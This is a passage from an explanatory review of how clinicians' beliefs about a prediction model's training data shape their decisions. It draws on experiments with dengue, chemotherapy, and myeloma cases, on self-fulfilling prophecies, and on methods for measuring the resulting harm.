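Participants were more likely to resist the skewed tool, but it still influenced them. Advice from the balanced tool lowered their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the skewed tool raised them by about 58%. As participants worked through the cases with the skewed tool, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the tool reinforcing base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a disease is. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as anchoring on the tool's answers.

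The balanced tool was also unrealistic, because equal numbers of colds and dengue cases are very different from the frequencies in Europe. Its probabilities would also need a large correction there. The low rate of switching to the skewed tool's correct advice may not have been a failure of judgement. That tool often suggested dengue, and a participant who remembered how rare the disease was had good reason to reject the suggestion, even when the researchers counted it as correct.

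The experiment shows that skewed training data can shift lay people's diagnoses even after they have learned which diseases are common. It provides little evidence about clinicians, because the participants rated their medical expertise at 2.85 out of 7 on average and the task did not involve a prognosis or a choice of treatment. The researchers also did not ask what participants believed about the training data, so the results cannot show whether a mistaken belief about it caused the errors.

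Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced datasets. If a tool reports probabilities, training it on balanced data could create the problem that the odds formula corrects. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) warns that rebalancing can distort predicted risks, and cites earlier research in which models developed without rebalancing were calibrated at least as well as those developed with it.

### How patients' characteristics were distributed

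Nyberg and colleagues simulated clinicians who were wrong about the average weight of past patients. The mistake was harmless when the model was well-specified, but it could cause harm with the flawed model, a line that had no intercept and was therefore forced through zero.

In the chemotherapy example, past patients of a given weight lived for 14 + 0.025 × weight months on average. An ordinary fitted line has both an intercept and a slope, so with enough data it will match this relationship, and predict 16 months for a patient who weighs 80, whether the past patients were mostly light or mostly heavy. A clinician who wrongly believes that past patients weighed 50 on average, but is right about the extra dose, will still infer from the 16 months that the drug's effect is 1 month per unit. The mistake only makes them allow about three days for chance instead of one.

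Only the slope of a line through zero can be adjusted. The best-fitting slope is roughly the patients' average survival divided by their average weight, so it depends on which patients the model was trained on. With the true average weight of 80, the slope is 0.197 and the model predicts 15.8 months for a patient who weighs 80. If past patients had weighed 50 on average, the slope would have been 0.294 and the prediction for the same patient 23.5 months. A clinician who believes the average was 50 therefore expects a prediction of 23.5 months, sees 15.8 and concludes that the drug is weaker than they thought.

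To find the effect that fits the prediction, the clinician solves

15.8 = 80 × [0.125 × effect − 0.1 + (12 + 2 × effect) × m ÷ (m² + 100)],

where m is the believed average weight and 100 is the variance of the weights. The calculation is simplified in the same way as before, and the clinician initially puts the drug's effect at 1.

| Believed average weight | Prediction the clinician expects | Inferred effect of one unit | Expected gain | Dose given |
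|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.5 months | 0.41 months | 4.1 months | 10 units |
| 60 | 20.2 months | 0.65 months | 6.5 months | 20 units |
| 80 (true) | 15.8 months | 1 month | 10 months | 20 units |
| 100 | 13.1 months | 1.23 months | 12.3 months | 20 units |

The clinician who believes that the average was 50 gives the lower dose, and the patient's life expectancy is 14 months instead of 24. Without the model, the clinician would have given 20 units, and the mistaken belief would have been harmless.

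A real clinician who believed that weights average 50 with a standard deviation of 10 might doubt that average after seeing a patient who weighs 80, because such a patient would be very unusual. The simulated clinicians were almost certain of the average (their belief about it had a standard deviation of only 0.1), so one heavy patient hardly changed their minds. They also allowed correctly for the missing intercept, so the harm came from their mistaken belief about weights.

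Few clinical models lack an intercept, but many could have the wrong shape in other ways. If risk is flat until the age of 60 and then climbs steeply, a straight line will be nearly level if fitted mainly to younger people and steep if fitted mainly to older people. The ages of past patients then affect what a clinician should infer from the model's predictions, just as their weights did. Nyberg and colleagues tested only the missing intercept. Their simulations also cannot show what happens when the data include no patients like the new one, because in the framework the new patient comes from the same population as the past patients.

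### Cardiovascular models in new populations

An older study, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, tested what can happen when doctors use a cardiovascular model on a new population without adjusting it. It applied models published between 1990 and 2015 to patients from clinical trials. The researchers called a model harmful at a given risk threshold if treating only the patients it placed above that threshold gave a worse balance of correct and unnecessary treatment than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. They tested thresholds equal to the average risk in the trial, half that risk and twice that risk.

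The 132 evaluations covered 89 models. The model was beneficial or neutral at all three thresholds in only 22 of the evaluations. The typical prediction error was about half the average risk.

| Version of the model | Evaluations with no harm at any of the three thresholds |
|---|---|
| As published | 22 (17%) |
| Intercept updated | 53 (40%) |
| Intercept and slope updated | 87 (66%) |

Updating the intercept multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, as the odds formula does. This removed all the harm at the threshold equal to the average risk, but much less of it at the other two. Many models also exaggerated the differences between patients, which a new intercept cannot fix. The calibration slope measures this exaggeration. With a slope of 0.5, a patient whose predicted odds are four times another's has actual odds only twice as high. For models of chronic heart failure, the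 median slope was 0.46. In *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability'*, the developers of a model for surgical patients report intercepts close to the ideal value of zero at outside hospitals, but still report slopes as low as 0.48 for acute kidney injury and another complication.

The 17% is not an estimate of how many current models are safe to use, because the models are old, the researchers used whatever trial data they could obtain, and trial participants tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. No clinicians took part, and the calculation assumes that doctors would follow each threshold exactly. A doctor who knew that the patients differed from the training population might have given the prediction less weight.

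If van Amsterdam's theory is right, differences in recorded characteristics alone should not have upset the calibration of sound prognostic models. Some models were probably poorly built, and the populations also differed in the care they received. For example, the researchers tested a model developed from heart attack patients who had all received clot-dissolving drugs. Fewer than half the patients in the test trial had received these drugs, and some had joined the trial only after leaving hospital. The model's discrimination fell by 24%. Updating the intercept could have matched the average prediction to the new patients' outcomes, but it would not have shown a doctor how much of the difference was due to the drugs.

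## What clinicians do when told about the training data

Telling clinicians which patients were in a model's training data might correct their wrong assumptions about it. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested part of this approach with 32 physicians, who chose treatments for invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Before they knew anything about the training data, most physicians switched to the treatment favoured by the model's predictions when these contradicted a clinical trial. When they learned that the data included no similar patients, they became less confident but often kept their choice.

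### The myeloma experiment

Every patient was a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma, and the physician had to choose between "treatment red" and "treatment blue". The researchers varied how well the patient could look after himself and whether he had chronic kidney disease, high-risk genetic changes in the cancer, or the lung condition chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each physician worked through the 12 resulting scenarios, labelled A to L, in random order.

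Physicians saw the information in the same order in every scenario. They first saw the results of a simulated randomised trial, in which the red treatment kept patients alive and free of worsening disease for longer than the blue one, with similar side effects. A banner showed whether the patient in the scenario would have qualified for the trial. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for him under each treatment. Last, they read whether the model's training data represented patients like him and saw figures for its accuracy. After each step, they chose a treatment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. Once they had seen the predictions, they also rated how reliable the predictions were.

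The trial results were the same in all 12 scenarios, but the model's predictions depended on the patient. If his cancer had high-risk genetic changes, the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment. If he had COPD, it predicted more side effects with red, except in two scenarios where it predicted more with the blue treatment. The training data included no patients with kidney disease.

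### Switching before any disclosure

In scenarios C and D, the patient qualified for the trial but had high-risk genetic changes, and the model's predictions contradicted the trial results. All 32 physicians chose the red treatment after seeing the trial results. After seeing the predictions, 21 (66%) switched to blue in scenario C, where side effects were similar, and 28 (88%) switched in scenario D, where the model also predicted more side effects with red. Physicians' average confidence in their choice fell by about one point in both scenarios.

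The Danish physicians and the radiologists in earlier experiments gave AI predictions too little weight, whereas most physicians in Hussain and colleagues' study let a prediction override a randomised trial. The display labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may have made the predictions seem more relevant. The physicians also had to pick one of the two treatments and could not postpone the decision or ask for more information.

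Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer uncritically to a computer's output. That may be too harsh, because the simulation had no correct answer. A trial's average benefit can hide a group of patients who do not benefit, and a physician might reasonably suspect that patients with high-risk genetic changes are such a group. Switching because of a model whose quality was still unknown is harder to defend. One participant wrote afterwards that the model's results were "easy to throw out" when the two sources disagreed, but most physicians in scenarios C and D rejected the trial's results instead.

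These choices partly support the premise that doctors will change their view of a treatment because of a prediction. The support is limited because the model gave a separate prediction for each treatment, so the physicians only had to compare the two. The clinician in Nyberg and colleagues' framework has to work out a treatment's effect from a single survival figure.

### When the data included no similar patients

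In scenarios I to L, the patient had kidney disease and was too unwell to qualify for the trial. The table shows how many of the 32 physicians chose red after each step. The last column gives the number who changed treatment, in either direction, after reading that the training data did not represent patients like this one.

| Scenario | What the model predicted | Red after trial results | Red after predictions | Red after disclosure | Changed after disclosure |
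|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Survival benefit from red, similar side effects | 27 | 29 | 24 | 7 |
| J | Survival benefit from red, more side effects with blue | 21 | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| K | No survival benefit from red, similar side effects | 25 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| L | No survival benefit from red, more side effects with blue | 21 | 27 | 18 | 9 |

The most striking result was in scenario K, where the predictions led 23 physicians to switch from red to blue, leaving 30 in favour of blue. When the physicians learned that the model had no data on similar patients, only two of the 30 went back to red, and one other physician switched from red to blue. Average confidence fell from 6.4 to 5.5 and the reliability rating from 5.6 to 4.8.

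Three changes is no more than occurred without the warning. In scenarios D and F, three physicians also changed their choice at the last step, after reading that the data did represent the patient. Physicians changed 15 of 256 choices (6%) across all eight scenarios with this reassuring message, compared with 25 of 128 (20%) across the four with the warning. The warning therefore seems to have had some effect on decisions, but not in the scenario where the model had changed the most minds.

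The patient in scenario G was the same as in K except that he had no kidney disease, and the predictions followed the same pattern. Unlike in K, the training data included similar patients. Physicians rated the predictions as much more reliable in G (6.5 against 4.8), but almost the same number chose blue at the end (27 in G and 29 in K). The comparison is imperfect because kidney disease might itself have influenced the choice of drug.

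More physicians changed their minds in scenarios J and L. In J, the predictions led seven physicians to switch to red, and the warning then led six to choose blue, which nearly restored the original split. In L, nine of the 27 who had chosen red switched to blue after the warning, so a warning can evidently change a decision without leading the physician to a better one. Nothing the nine had seen favoured blue. Patients in the trial had done better on red, and the model predicted no difference in survival and more side effects with blue.

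The difference may arise because the predictions that pushed physicians towards red in J and L were about side effects, which physicians may find easier to discount than predictions about survival. In written comments, participants described putting survival first. Alternatively, physicians who had just changed treatment because of the model may have been reluctant to change again. They lowered their reliability rating by only 0.8 points in K, compared with about 1.5 in the other three scenarios. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and only a handful of people account for the difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, the treatment changes that followed the warning were not statistically significant in any scenario.

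It is also unclear what a physician in scenario K should have done. The trial would have excluded this patient, so going back to red meant relying on other evidence that might not apply to him. A patient who qualified for the trial but was not represented in the model's training data would have made a clearer test, because physicians would have had sound evidence to fall back on. Hussain and colleagues left out this combination, partly to shorten the study.

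### A warning, a formality or a reason for trust

Six of the physicians agreed to talk through scenario K in a short interview. Before they had any information about the model's quality, all six chose the treatment it favoured. One assumed that the model was "taking something specific about the patient into account". The six then reacted very differently to the same disclosure.

One physician treated the disclosure about the training data as a warning, saying, "This knocked down my confidence". Another said that such models tend to do badly on cases outside their training data. A third called the disclosure "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance", but also found it reassuring, saying, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it".

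The accuracy figures probably encouraged the more relaxed readings, because they appeared directly below the statement about the training data. In the researchers' sample text, the c statistic for survival was 0.91 in myeloma patients from several other institutions. A model can score that high overall and still fail completely in a small group. If 5% of the test patients had kidney disease, the model could rank them no better than chance and still score 0.91 overall, as long as it scored about 0.95 on comparisons among the rest. One interviewee concluded that the model "still performed well" despite the gap in its data, but a physician would need a figure for patients with kidney disease to support that conclusion.

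Hussain and colleagues also report that when interviewees learned about the missing patients, they tended to favour the treatment supported by the trial, whereas almost nobody in the survey returned to that treatment. The researchers suspect that physicians behaved differently because someone was watching. The interviews involved six volunteers and were documented in field notes instead of recordings, so they are evidence that several interpretations exist but not of how common each one is.

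### Reacting to a check without understanding it

In scenarios C, E and I, the physicians also read that the researchers had checked the model by using it to repeat the trial on the records of ordinary patients who resembled the trial's participants. If the model reproduced the trial's result, that was a reason to trust its predictions.

The physicians' ratings moved in a sensible direction after this check. In scenario E, their average confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.6 when the check succeeded and fell to 5.8 when it failed. Their rating of the model's reliability fell from 6.8 to 5.1 after a failure. Their choices hardly changed: 27 physicians chose red before the check, 27 after a success and 26 after a failure.

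At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants to describe the check in their own words. Twenty of the 32 were unsure or gave a wrong answer. Seven correctly described it as simulating a trial with observational data.

A physician can respond to the word "failed" without understanding the check, because the word already implies that the model deserves less trust. Information about past treatment, such as a statement that doctors operated on 80% of similar patients, doesn't by itself imply that the model deserves more or less trust. The physician has to work out what it implies about the prediction, which is harder than moving a rating up or down.

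### What the physicians learned about past treatment

The disclosure did include one fact about past care. The researchers' sample text for a well-represented patient stated that similar patients in the training data had been equally likely to receive the red or blue treatment. It also explained that the developers had fitted a separate model for each treatment group. The experiment tested whether physicians cared that patients were missing from the training data, but not how they would respond if told that past doctors had strongly preferred one drug.

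Confounding is possible even with an equal split between treatments. If doctors tended to give red to patients who looked frailer, a physician who took "equally likely" to mean "chosen at random" would blame the drug for those patients' shorter survival. The researchers did not ask participants how they had interpreted that phrase.

The results may not hold for more experienced doctors. Of the 284 physicians invited, 32 took part (11%). Sixteen were residents in internal medicine, 13 were fellows training in blood diseases and cancer, and only three had completed their training. None was over 40. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports signs that more experienced clinicians trust AI advice less than junior ones do. A sample made up mostly of trainees may therefore overstate how readily doctors follow a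 model.

The fixed order of information also matters, because the physicians learned about the training data only after they had seen the predictions and committed to a treatment. A physician who first read that a model had no data on patients with kidney disease might have given its predictions less weight from the start. The drugs, trial results and predictions were all invented, which kept physicians from relying on what they knew about real ones.

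### Longer descriptions of a model

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) varied how much physicians learned about a tool. The 420 participants were American specialists in family or internal medicine, with an average of 18 years in practice. Each read about a 33-year-old woman and an invented AI tool called MedAssist, which gave a score for either prescribing an antidepressant or referring her for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

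The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive a five- or ten-sentence description of the tool. Both versions covered how the hospital used the tool and which patient records it drew on. The longer one also covered where the developers had built and trained the tool, what data they had used and how accurately it discriminated between patients.

The extra information made little difference. Physicians who read the longer description agreed slightly more with the statement "I am confident in this decision", by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two groups made almost the same clinical decisions and gave almost the same ratings of whether MedAssist had improved their confidence or the patient's care. Previous experience of AI had a clearer association with the answers. Physicians who had used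 AI or knew it well rated MedAssist's contribution to care 0.35 points higher.

This experiment was much larger than the myeloma experiment, but its question was narrower. Kim and colleagues did not compare reassuring facts about the training data with worrying ones, and they added three kinds of information at once. A physician who learns only that a tool has a described training set and a good accuracy score has no particular reason to change a decision. The null result is therefore compatible with the fall in ratings in the myeloma experiment, where the disclosure stated that the data did not cover the patient.

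In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, 79% of survey respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. The question was about how AI works in general, so the answers do not contradict the MedAssist results. They do suggest caution about using clinicians' expectations to predict the effects of a disclosure.

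An older experiment with lay people raises another possibility, that openness increases trust regardless of what is disclosed. Ashoori and Weisz (2019, *In AI We Trust?*) asked 320 online participants to rate invented processes for setting prison sentences and planning meals. Participants gave higher trust ratings when the description promised information about how the model had been trained and tested. They never saw that information, so they could not have judged whether the data were any good. The myeloma physician who felt more confident because the disclosure was honest seems to have reasoned similarly.

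### How patients react to undisclosed data

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 3,000 American adults that compared the effects of favorable information about training data, unfavorable information and no information. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Six times, they chose between two clinic visits that differed in six ways.

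One of the six features was the training data. Respondents were 11.9 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the system had learned from data representative of the American population than if they were given no information about the data. Data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference compared with no information. The presence of a clinician had a larger effect than representative data, raising the probability by 18.4 points, and a system that outperformed specialists raised it by 32.5 points compared with one that did worse than a general practitioner.

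Respondents may have assumed that undisclosed data were skewed, which would explain why not describing the data had the same effect as saying they were skewed. They may also have reacted to "representative" as a mark of quality without thinking much about the alternative. Bracic and colleagues did not ask what respondents believed about undisclosed data.

Before the myeloma physicians were told about the training data, they gave the predictions average reliability ratings of between 5.5 and 6.0 in the eight scenarios where the patient did not qualify for the trial. The ratings rose to between 6.5 and 7.0 when the physicians learned that the data included similar patients, and fell to between 3.9 and 4.8 when they learned that it did not. Without this information, the physicians seem to have held a middling view of the model rather than assuming the worst. The two experiments differ in too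 many ways to compare directly, and the survey concerned diagnosis, where past treatment matters less.

### What clinicians say they need to know

*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians worked in specialist hospitals and had all come across AI tools at work. Most wanted to be able to compare their own patient with the training population.

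Clinicians asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and which patients the developers had left out. One was willing to extrapolate from a Dutch population to local patients, but wanted to see the patients' characteristics first. Another said a busy doctor could easily forget, for example, that a model does not apply during pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30. Clinicians also wanted to know about class imbalance, meaning the over-representation of some kinds of patient or outcome, which distorted diagnoses in the dengue experiment. One asked whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes, would suit a patient at stage N2, where the spread is greater.

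The interviewees disagreed about what should happen when a patient falls outside the model's scope. Some AI experts wanted the software to block the prediction or display a warning. Some clinicians preferred to decide for themselves, and one pointed out that a person of 72 can be fitter than their age suggests. Others doubted that busy colleagues would read warnings. The myeloma experiment partly supports their doubts about warnings. Its physicians read the warning, but many kept their choice.

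The list of needs does not include how doctors had treated the patients in the data. The list comes from only eight clinicians, so it does not prove that doctors in general overlook past treatment. Mingels notes that many of the clinicians seemed to lack a detailed understanding of AI, which may have limited what they could ask for. But even with everything on the list, including the dataset's origin, size and exclusions, a clinician might not know whether a predicted risk of 16% came from patients who mostly had surgery or mostly did not.

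An example in the same paper shows why the omission matters. INFLUENCE is a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed treatment intended to cure them. Mingels cites a study that used it to guide the choice of initial treatment and got inadequate recommendations. A patient choosing her first treatment may match the tool's training population in age and tumour type, but everyone in that population had already finished treatment.

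That case shows a misuse but doesn't establish what the users believed. The experiments with physicians also leave this unknown. Hussain and colleagues measured choices, confidence and perceived reliability, and Kim and colleagues measured similar outcomes, but neither team measured what treatment physicians thought past patients had received. Their results therefore cannot show how many clinicians hold the kind of mistaken belief that Nyberg and colleagues simulated, or whether a plain statement about past treatment would correct it.

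## How the harm can be measured

Researchers often advise hospitals to keep checking a model's accuracy after they start using it. Such checks can miss the harm from a clinician's mistaken belief. In the chemotherapy example, the clinician who overestimates past doses sees a prediction of 16 months and gives 10 units. The patient can then expect to live 14 months, two fewer than predicted. Without the model, the same clinician would give 20 units and the patient could expect to live 24 months, eight more than predicted. The prediction is therefore more accurate when the clinician uses it, even though using it shortens the patient's expected survival by 10 months.

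### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

A harmful model can also look accurate when doctors use it to apply a fixed rule. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

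The example is hypothetical and has no figures, so I use invented ones to show how the harm could go unnoticed. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and radiotherapy improves survival only for those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Predicted survival | Actual survival, everyone treated | Actual survival, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50% | 30% |
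| Model's c statistic | | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months under the new rule, yet the c statistic rises because the outcomes of the two groups are now further apart. Someone who monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working better.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed a simple setting in which past doctors treated everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups. The new rule treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. They call a model harmful to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new rule than under past practice, and self-fulfilling if its c statistic stays the same or rises under the new rule. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good prognosis. If the treatment benefits both groups, the rule always harms the patients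 who lose it, and the c statistic always rises. This is true however accurate the model was before its introduction.

A model's measured performance can also fall because the model helped patients. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have a heart attack. Doctors then use the model to give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves that group's risk to 15%. With 100 patients in each group, the c statistic falls from 0.66 to 0.56, even though there are 15 fewer heart attacks. A hospital might see the lower c statistic and withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

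A change in the c statistic therefore has no fixed meaning. In the simple setting, its meaning depends on past practice and on the new rule:

| New rule | Past practice | If the c statistic rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
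| Treat patients with a poor prognosis | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using this method to look for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without proper testing, but advise against relying on it for new models. It does not cover the more common case in which doctors treated some patients and not others in the past. In numerical experiments, they found harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, and the c statistic rose by more than 0.1 in some cases.

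Checking calibration would show that something had changed at the medical centre, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in lung cancer and concludes that the model would still be accurate after its introduction. With the figures above, the model would still rank patients accurately, but it would no longer be calibrated. However, a loss of calibration does not necessarily indicate harm, since the model in the heart attack example also loses its calibration, and there the cause is a benefit. If the centre then retrained its model on the new records, the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours would fall to 30%. The model would be calibrated again, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look even stronger.

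The 2025 paper also proves that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated only if, in each group, doctors treat as before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. It concludes that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions, which is too strong if the treatment has burdens that the model does not predict. If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

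There is little evidence of how often such harm occurs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook, but do not measure the score's effect on survival. Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (April 2025) that AI models for predicting outcomes were not yet widely used in the British health service.

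### How a prophecy can create a mistaken belief

A doctor at the medical centre may know exactly how past patients were treated and still wrongly assume that patients with short predicted survival have little to gain from radiotherapy. In Nyberg and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, every patient gains equally from each unit of treatment, and clinicians make mistakes because of what they believe about past patients.

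A clinician's belief about past care can be correct for the original model but become wrong when the centre changes its practice and retrains the model. After retraining, the predicted survival of 30% for fast-growing tumours describes patients who had no radiotherapy. Suppose a clinician knows that about 30% of such patients survive without radiotherapy, but still believes that the patients in the records received it. The clinician will conclude that radiotherapy does not improve survival.

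### Outcomes with and without the model

To measure the harm directly, researchers need to compare the outcomes of the same clinicians' decisions with and without the model. Nyberg and colleagues define the effect of support for a patient with characteristics x as

E[Y | x, do(A = treatment chosen with the model)] − E[Y | x, do(A = treatment chosen without it)].

Both expected outcomes depend on how the treatment really works, whatever the clinician believes. In the chemotherapy example, the effect is 14 − 24 = −10 months of survival.

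Comparing new patients with past ones can give a very different answer. Past patients who weighed 80 lived for 16 months on average, so a hospital that compared them with patients treated after the model's introduction would find a loss of only two months. The hospital would also blame the model for the results of a clinician who gives 10 units with or without it. Outcomes may also change for unrelated reasons, such as a new drug.

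A study also has to specify what clinicians do with the model. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison of "model-guided care versus usual care" is too vague. Clinicians may follow a recommendation or depart from it, and patients may not receive the treatment the clinician chose, for example because they refuse it or no bed is free. These possibilities combine into four versions of care with the model, which can have different outcomes.

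To detect harm from a mistaken belief about the training population, researchers should let clinicians respond to the prediction as they normally would, and leave the usual obstacles to treatment in place in both groups. If researchers instead required clinicians to treat everyone above a certain predicted risk, they would be testing that threshold, and the clinicians' beliefs could not affect the result.

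Routine records are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Yang and colleagues point out that a clinician whose treatment agrees with a model may have chosen that treatment independently. A log may show that a prediction appeared on screen, but not that the clinician considered it before deciding. Records also rarely include the clinician's beliefs about past care.

### What participants in an experiment need to know

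If an experiment shows that clinicians do worse with a model, a mistaken belief may not be the cause. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) distinguishes four sources of loss. The examples in the last column use the chemotherapy model.

| Source of loss | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The participant starts from different beliefs than the researchers use to work out the best decision | Believes that past patients received 30 units on average, when they received 12 |
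| Receiver | The participant misreads the information | Reads 16 months as 6 |
| Updating | The participant does not revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule | Still thinks the effect is 0.3 after a prediction that implies 1 |
| Optimization | The participant does not choose the best option given their own beliefs | Expects a gain of ten months but gives the lower dose |

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best one. Participants need to know the possible outcomes, the available choices and how the researchers will score their choices. They also need enough information to work out what the prediction implies about the outcome. With a treatment-naive model, what the prediction implies depends on how past patients were treated. A participant who has to guess how they were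 treated may reason well and still guess wrong.

Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published at computing conferences between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The standard does not assume that people are rational. A randomised experiment that falls short of it can still show that a model changed people's decisions.

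Participants who know how past patients were treated cannot be wrong about it. To study mistaken beliefs, researchers can give different participants different accounts of past care and score their choices against more than one possible truth.

### A sketch of an experiment

The design below is a sketch of a possible study, with invented figures. Physicians decide whether to offer an operation to invented patients. In one case, they are told that the risk of death is 40% without the operation, and that the operation lowers it by either 5 or 10 percentage points, with equal probability. Because of its complications, the operation is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 7 points. A treatment-naive model predicts a risk of 36%. It was trained on many thousands of similar patients, some of whom were chosen at random for the operation.

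Two different histories would produce this prediction:

- 40% of past patients had the operation, and it lowers the risk by 10 points: 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 36
- 80% of past patients had the operation, and it lowers the risk by 5 points: 40 − 0.8 × 5 = 36

The researchers randomly assign physicians to four groups. The first group decides without the prediction, and the other three see it. The second group is also told that 40% of past patients had the operation, the third is told that 80% did, and the fourth is given no figure. The case looks the same to a physician whichever history is true, so the researchers can score every choice against both. The table shows what a rational physician would do in the first three groups. The score is the reduction in risk minus the 7 points needed to make the operation worthwhile, or zero if the physician does not operate.

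| What the physician sees | Choice | Score if 40% had the operation | Score if 80% had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Operate | +3 | −2 |
| Prediction, "40% had the operation" | Operate | +3 | −2 |
| Prediction, "80% had the operation" | Do not operate | 0 | 0 |

Without the prediction, the expected reduction is 7.5 points, so the physician operates. With it, a physician who believes that 80% of past patients had the operation infers a reduction of 5 points and decides against it. The support is harmful if the true share was 40%, because it lowers the score from +3 to 0, but it raises the score from −2 to 0 if the share was 80%.

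The researchers would also ask physicians, before and after the prediction, how many past patients had the operation, how much it lowers the risk and how sure they are. Hullman and colleagues recommend rewarding such answers with a scoring rule under which people do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose physicians who read "80%" lower their estimate of the operation's benefit and then decide against it, while those who read "40%" do neither. Because physicians were randomly assigned which figure they read, their belief about past care would be the likely cause. If physicians choose badly even when the researchers score them against the history they were given, something else must be the cause, such as how they update their beliefs.

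The group with no statement would show what physicians assume when nobody tells them about past care. The myeloma experiment did not measure this. Asking physicians about past care could make them think about it, so the researchers could ask half of this group only after they have made their decisions.

Hullman and colleagues also advise simulating a rational participant before running an experiment. In this sketch, a simulation would show that a rational participant makes the same choice when told "40% had the operation" as when given no prediction. An experiment that compared only those two conditions could not detect a benefit from the model, however well physicians reasoned. Other cases would need different figures.

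When researchers invent the patients, they know which choice is best, but more realistic cases may need another standard. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a preregistered trial, measured how often participants selected optimal treatments and analysed quality scores assigned by experts. Expert scores could miss the harm studied here if the experts shared the participants' mistaken belief about past care.

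### An audit before a model is introduced

Nyberg and colleagues propose that hospitals use their framework to look for harmful beliefs before clinicians start using a model. The audit has four steps:

1. Ask the future users what they believe about past treatment, the characteristics of past patients, their outcomes and the treatment's effect.
2. Simulate each user's decisions and their patients' outcomes, with and without the model.
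3. Identify the users whose simulated patients do worse with the model, and the belief responsible.
4. Adapt those users' training to correct that belief.

The audit assumes that people update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, and Nyberg and colleagues state that researchers would first have to establish whether this assumption is valid for human users. If clinicians respond to predictions as weakly as the Danish physicians did, the audit could raise false alarms by flagging clinicians whose decisions should change according to Bayes' rule, but who might not revise their beliefs enough to choose differently.

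The audit also needs clinicians to say precisely how sure they are. In the earlier example with good trial evidence, a small change in how sure the clinician was about past doses changed the decision. Few people could describe their uncertainty that precisely, so the auditors would have to test a range of values for each clinician.

Another difficulty is that the simulation requires knowing the treatment's true effect. If the hospital knew it precisely, it could tell the clinicians, who would not need to infer it from a prediction. In practice, the auditors would have to repeat the simulation for every plausible effect, and might find that the model helps a clinician under some of these effects and harms them under others.

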